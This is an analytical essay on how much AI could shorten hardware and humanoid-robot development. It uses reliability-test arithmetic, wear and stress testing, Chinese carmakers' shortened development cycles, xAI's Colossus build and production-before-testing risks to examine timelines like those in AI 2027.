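Nissan's finance chief, Jérémie Papin, has offered a value for the fixed part. He thinks there is an "incompressible time" of about 12 months between a digital model and physical production, according to TechSpot. How much AI could add then depends on how fast people already work:

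| Schedule today | Fixed share, if 12 months can't be cut | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 48 months, a traditional car | 25% | 4 times |
| 24 months, a new Chinese electric car | 50% | 2 times |
| 21 months, Renault's latest Twingo | 57% | 1.75 times |
| 16 months, planned for the Dacia Hipster | 75% | 1.3 times |

Every row ends at 12 months, so a claim that AI will make hardware development five times faster means little without a baseline. The claim is easiest to defend when the baseline is slow.

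Papin's figure of one year is one executive's estimate for a large carmaker, and it may be too long for a humanoid, which has no big body panels to press. The formula also assumes that the steps stay the same. Cutting the number of prototype rounds is the best way past the limit. An engineer who needs three rounds instead of eight avoids all the waiting in the other five, including waiting that no one could have shortened.

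### Random failures and wear

Testing takes more or less time depending on how a machine fails. Suppose a factory owner wants robots that run for an average of 10,000 hours between random failures, the kind that are as likely in a new robot as in an old one. A faulty chip is an example. Chen (2023), in slides for a NASA electronics workshop, gives the formula for a test in which nothing fails:

highest plausible failure rate = –ln(α) / (number of units × hours each)

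For 90% confidence, α is 0.1 and –ln(0.1) is about 2.3. The robots must therefore run for a total of about 23,000 hours without a failure to show that they fail no more than once every 10,000 hours.

If failures are random, those hours can be divided among any number of robots. Reliability Analytics explains that testing one unit for 100 hours is then equivalent to testing ten for 10 hours each. One robot would need 2.6 years, 100 robots under ten days, and 1,000 robots about 23 hours. Tesla already builds several hundred robots a week, or 1,000 in two or three weeks.

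A robot whose true average was exactly 10,000 hours would pass the test only one time in ten, and a robot would need to average about 33,000 hours to have an even chance. Allowing a single failure raises the total test time to about 39,000 hours, which 1,000 robots could still complete in under two days.

Wear is different because it depends on the age of each robot. Gear teeth lose metal, cables crack where they bend, and grease breaks down. After a day, 1,000 new robots have run for a total of 24,000 hours, but no joint has more than a day of wear. If a fault appears only after 10,000 hours, finding it takes nearly 14 months of running day and night, however many robots are tested. Standard life-test plans, such as the one in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999), apply when engineers have no pressing reason to doubt that failures are random, but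 gear wear is such a reason.

Testing many cars in parallel can miss wear that appears only after one car has driven a long way. NDTV's *China Is Developing Cars So Quickly That Regulators Fear Safety Risks* reports that some batteries in cars from the Chinese brand Aion failed after 150,000 km. A hundred test cars, each driving 1,000 km a day, could cover 3 million km in a month, but they would miss this fault because none would have passed 30,000 km. At the same daily distance, a car would take five months to reach 150,000 km.

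### What stress tests can replace

Engineers speed up wear by running a part hotter, faster or under a heavier load. If the extra stress ages a joint ten times as fast, 14 months of wear takes six weeks. The result is valid only if the stress causes the same failure as ordinary use. If the heat ruins a grease outright, engineers learn little about how the grease ages over a year at normal temperatures. Different parts also fail in different ways, so no single acceleration factor covers a whole robot. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards agency, lists failure mode as one basis for choosing a statistical model of lifetimes and has a separate model for fatigue.

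Removing idle time is a safer way to shorten testing. A Beijing government plan of November 2026 calls for robot hands that last a million cycles at their rated load, according to Qianlong's *目标2028年，北京具身智能机器人产业蓝图如何落地？* (2026). Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts at BMW, at a rate of about 72 an hour. At that rate, a million loads would take about 19 months of nonstop work. A test rig that closed the hand every two seconds would finish a million cycles in 23 days.

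Figure has tried something similar with legs. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that Figure had a Figure 03 walk on a treadmill for nine days, aiming to run it until it broke and expose faults that short demonstrations miss. The robot took 1.2 million steps, about as many as Figure estimates for the whole BMW deployment, in roughly a sixth of the running time.

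But the robot drew its power through a cable and loaded no metal, so the test provides very little evidence about forearms, the part that failed most at BMW. The test also lasted only nine days, or 216 hours. Even with no failures, a test of that length would show with 90% confidence only that random failures are at least 94 hours apart on average.

The Beijing plan also sets targets for 2028 of 2,000 hours between failures for the whole robot and a rated life of 15,000 hours for precision reducers. Because these are goals for leading manufacturers, most humanoids today probably fall short of them. A robot that met the failure target would be reliable enough for mass use. A million of them working around the clock would have 500 failures an hour, and if each repair took two hours, about 1,000 technicians would be at work at any moment. The reducer target is harder to verify because running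 a reducer for 15,000 hours takes more than 20 months. Without stress tests, a company would have to start by the spring of 2027 to finish before 2029.

### How Chinese carmakers halved their development time

The best recent evidence for faster hardware development comes from China. The consultancy AlixPartners found that Chinese carmakers had cut the time to develop a model from 40 months to about 20 by 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). McKinsey's *Automotive product development* estimates where the savings come from, using company announcements, outside data and interviews:

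| Change | Months saved |
|---|---|
| More simulation and more efficient testing | 9 to 11 |
| Developing software separately from hardware | 3 to 10 |
| Making more parts in-house and working closely with suppliers | 3 to 4 |
| Starting tools earlier and using softer moulds for test parts | 1 to 4 |
| Fewer models and more shared parts | 1 to 3 |
| Faster decisions and tighter project management | 1 to 3 |

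The savings add up to more than the actual gap between fast and slow carmakers, so either they overlap or no company gets all of them. The largest savings come from testing, which supports the short-lag argument because it means that testing time depends partly on method. Chinese carmakers do 65% of their tests in software, compared with 40% to 50% elsewhere, and McKinsey thinks that full use of virtual tests can halve the number of physical prototypes.

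Management saves the least time. This counts against Kokotajlo's fivefold speed-up, which relies mainly on better management. His argument was about building factories, where there is more to coordinate, and superhuman engineers would help with every row of the table. Still, quick decisions alone have done little to speed up car development.

Some of the time saved came from testing less. Chinese electric-car makers drive about 600,000 km of durability tests on average, while foreign brands typically drive about 3 million km, according to AlixPartners research that TechSpot cites. TTNews' *'China Speed' Is the Global Auto Industry's New Benchmark* reports that J.D. Power's survey found that cars sold in China had become less dependable two years in a row. Some faults were found only after customers had the cars. In July 2026, XPeng recalled more than 30,000 vehicles because their air springs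 could develop faults after use in hot, humid conditions.

Companies can also save time without skipping tests. Renault developed the Twingo in 21 months, partly because its plant in Slovenia started assembling production lines before the last prototypes were ready. About 45% of the car's components came from China, where suppliers deliver prototype parts almost immediately, according to a Renault executive.

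### AI tools in car design

Carmakers already use AI to review digital designs, which otherwise requires checking tens of thousands of components by hand. NDTV reports that the design company IAT and China's carmakers' association estimate AI could cut development time from about two years to 18 months. That is a speed-up of a third, far short of fivefold. The estimate is weak evidence about superhuman engineers, though, because it covers tools that work alongside human teams.

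Simulation is the main route to larger time savings, but its errors are hardest to find where they matter most. A simulated joint wears out only in the ways its designers have included. Superhuman designers would include more of them and could learn a lot from existing records of failed machines. No such records exist for a new grease or fingertip skin, so somebody has to age a sample to get them. According to Cao, Fu Yuwu, honorary president of the China Society of Automotive Engineers, says simulation makes development faster and cheaper but can never replace tests on real roads.

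### Suppliers and safety approval

Each round of prototypes also has to wait for parts. In the region around Shanghai, an electric-car maker can often find every component within 200 miles, according to TTNews. Beijing wants a similar supply of parts for robots, and its plan would cut the delivery time for sample parts after a design change to one or two days (Yang 2026, *北京力争建成具身智能机器人产业创新高地*).

If a robot needs ten rounds of changes and parts take four weeks each time, the team spends 40 weeks waiting. With two-day delivery, it waits less than three weeks. An American company with better AI could lose much of its advantage to a Chinese rival with closer suppliers, unless it built its own machine shop.

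How quickly a company can change a design also depends on the kind of change. S&P Global reports that Chinese carmakers now make some engineering changes within weeks or months of a crash test, particularly changes to things like shielding that don't affect the car's structure. A robot maker could probably replace a cover or a cable that quickly, but a new finger gear would take longer because the supplier might need new tools and the durability test would have to start again.

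Safety rules are a smaller obstacle than they look, at least for cars. China is raising the compulsory durability drive for electric and hybrid cars from 15,000 km to 30,000 km, which adds 15 days at 1,000 km a day. A fault found during the drive would cause a far longer delay than the drive itself.

Humanoids that work near people may face stricter rules, but a manufacturer can begin by using them in its own factories. Lambert says the robots in Tesla's plants stay in tightly controlled, supervised areas. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* would save the time spent on approvals, but they would not reduce the wear on a robot's gears.

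### Colossus in 122 days

People who expect very fast construction often mention Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis in 2024 for 100,000 Nvidia chips. Business Insider reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on a podcast that xAI had done in 19 days what would take others years, and called the feat "superhuman". Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* reports that he was comparing it with a normal build time of four years.

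The 19 days cover only the final stage, from the arrival of the first rack of computers to the start of training. According to NVIDIA, the building and the computer together took 122 days. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* calls the 19-day remark a little misleading for this reason. Compared with four years, 19 days would be a 77-fold speed-up. The full 122 days is a 12-fold speed-up, which is close to the tenth of the usual time that *AI 2027* mentions.

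Several advantages made the 122 days possible:

- The building already existed. It was a former appliance factory, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*.
- xAI took some of the AI chips meant for Tesla, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- Portable gas generators on the site supplied much of the early power, according to Lockwood.

A superintelligent manager could look for the same kinds of shortcut, and Colossus is good evidence that such shortcuts can save years. But they work best for a single project. The chips sent to Memphis were no longer available to Tesla, and a dozen robot plants converting at once couldn't all get priority from the same suppliers. Practice also saved less time than one might expect. According to Introl, doubling Colossus to 200,000 chips took another 92 days, only a quarter less than the first 100,000 took.

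Colossus is evidence about the conversion stage of the lag. It took four months, similar to the three to five and a half months Tesla needed between its last cars at Fremont and its first production robots. It is much weaker evidence about design and testing, because xAI was installing chips that Nvidia had already designed, tested and sold to other customers, while a humanoid with new hands would still have to be designed and tested.

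### Fewer experiments, run side by side

Advocates of a short lag have a good reply to most of these limits. A more capable AI researcher learns more from each experiment, so it needs fewer, and a rich company can run many experiments at once.

Suppose a human team needs eight rounds of prototypes, each with four weeks to get parts, one for assembly and five for testing. Development takes 80 weeks. If AI engineers need only three rounds and get their parts in a week, it takes 21 weeks, which is almost four times faster, even with assembly and testing taking as long as before in each round.

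Parallel testing is one way to cut eight rounds to three. The AIs could build 50 different robot hands instead of one, wear them all out at the same time, and combine the best features. At $100,000 each, the prototypes would cost $5 million, which is trivial for a large AI company. This approach works for any choice between designs that engineers can specify in advance, for finding random failures, and for parts that a rig can test separately from the rest of the robot.

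Running experiments in parallel helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, an early example of an AI-run laboratory, eight robot stations learned a task only about 2.5 times as fast as one. If the speedup fell short of eightfold because a fixed share of the work can't be split among robots, that share is about 31%, and no number of robots could make learning much more than three times faster. The same two results would also fit a pattern in which each added robot helps less than the one before, but the total speedup has no limit.

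Parallel testing also can't show how the finished robot will age. Faults often come from parts affecting one another, as when heat from a motor softens a nearby cable. So even after three rounds of redesign, the complete machine has to run for about as long as customers will use it, or go through a stress test that the engineers trust.

### Starting production before the tests finish

A company can avoid waiting for durability tests to finish by building robots while the tests are still running. Chinese carmakers get much of their speed from doing this with cars, according to John Paul MacDuffie, a University of Pennsylvania professor quoted by TTNews. Similarly, Tesla is already making Optimus robots, though these are not the version it plans to sell, which must still meet stricter durability standards, according to Lambert.

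The risk grows with the rate of production:

robots built before a fault appears = robots made each month × months until it appears

A fault that takes 3,000 hours to develop would appear after about four months of continuous work. A plant like Fremont at full output would have built around 360,000 robots by then. An industry making a million robots a month would have built 4 million, worth $40 billion at $10,000 each. Starting a small test fleet three months before mass production would cut the loss to about a month's output. Software updates could also reduce the loss, for example by making every robot move its wrist more gently.

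Cheap robots need less testing because they don't have to last long. If an hour of robot work replaces $20 of human labour, a $50,000 robot pays for itself in 2,500 hours, or about three and a half months of continuous use. A $20,000 robot needs 1,000 hours, or six weeks. The buyer could accept a robot that wore out soon afterwards, as Kokotajlo does, and the maker could prove with six weeks of testing that the robot lasted long enough.

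The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* leaves one to two months between the first dexterous robots and production of a million robots a month, enough time for 700 to 1,500 hours of continuous testing. That could be enough testing for a $20,000 robot, but not for one that cost $100,000 and had to run for 5,000 hours to pay for itself. Short-lived robots would also slow the growth that follows. If each one lasted six weeks, production of a million a month could never keep more than about 1.4 million at work, because after the first six weeks every new robot would replace a worn-out one.
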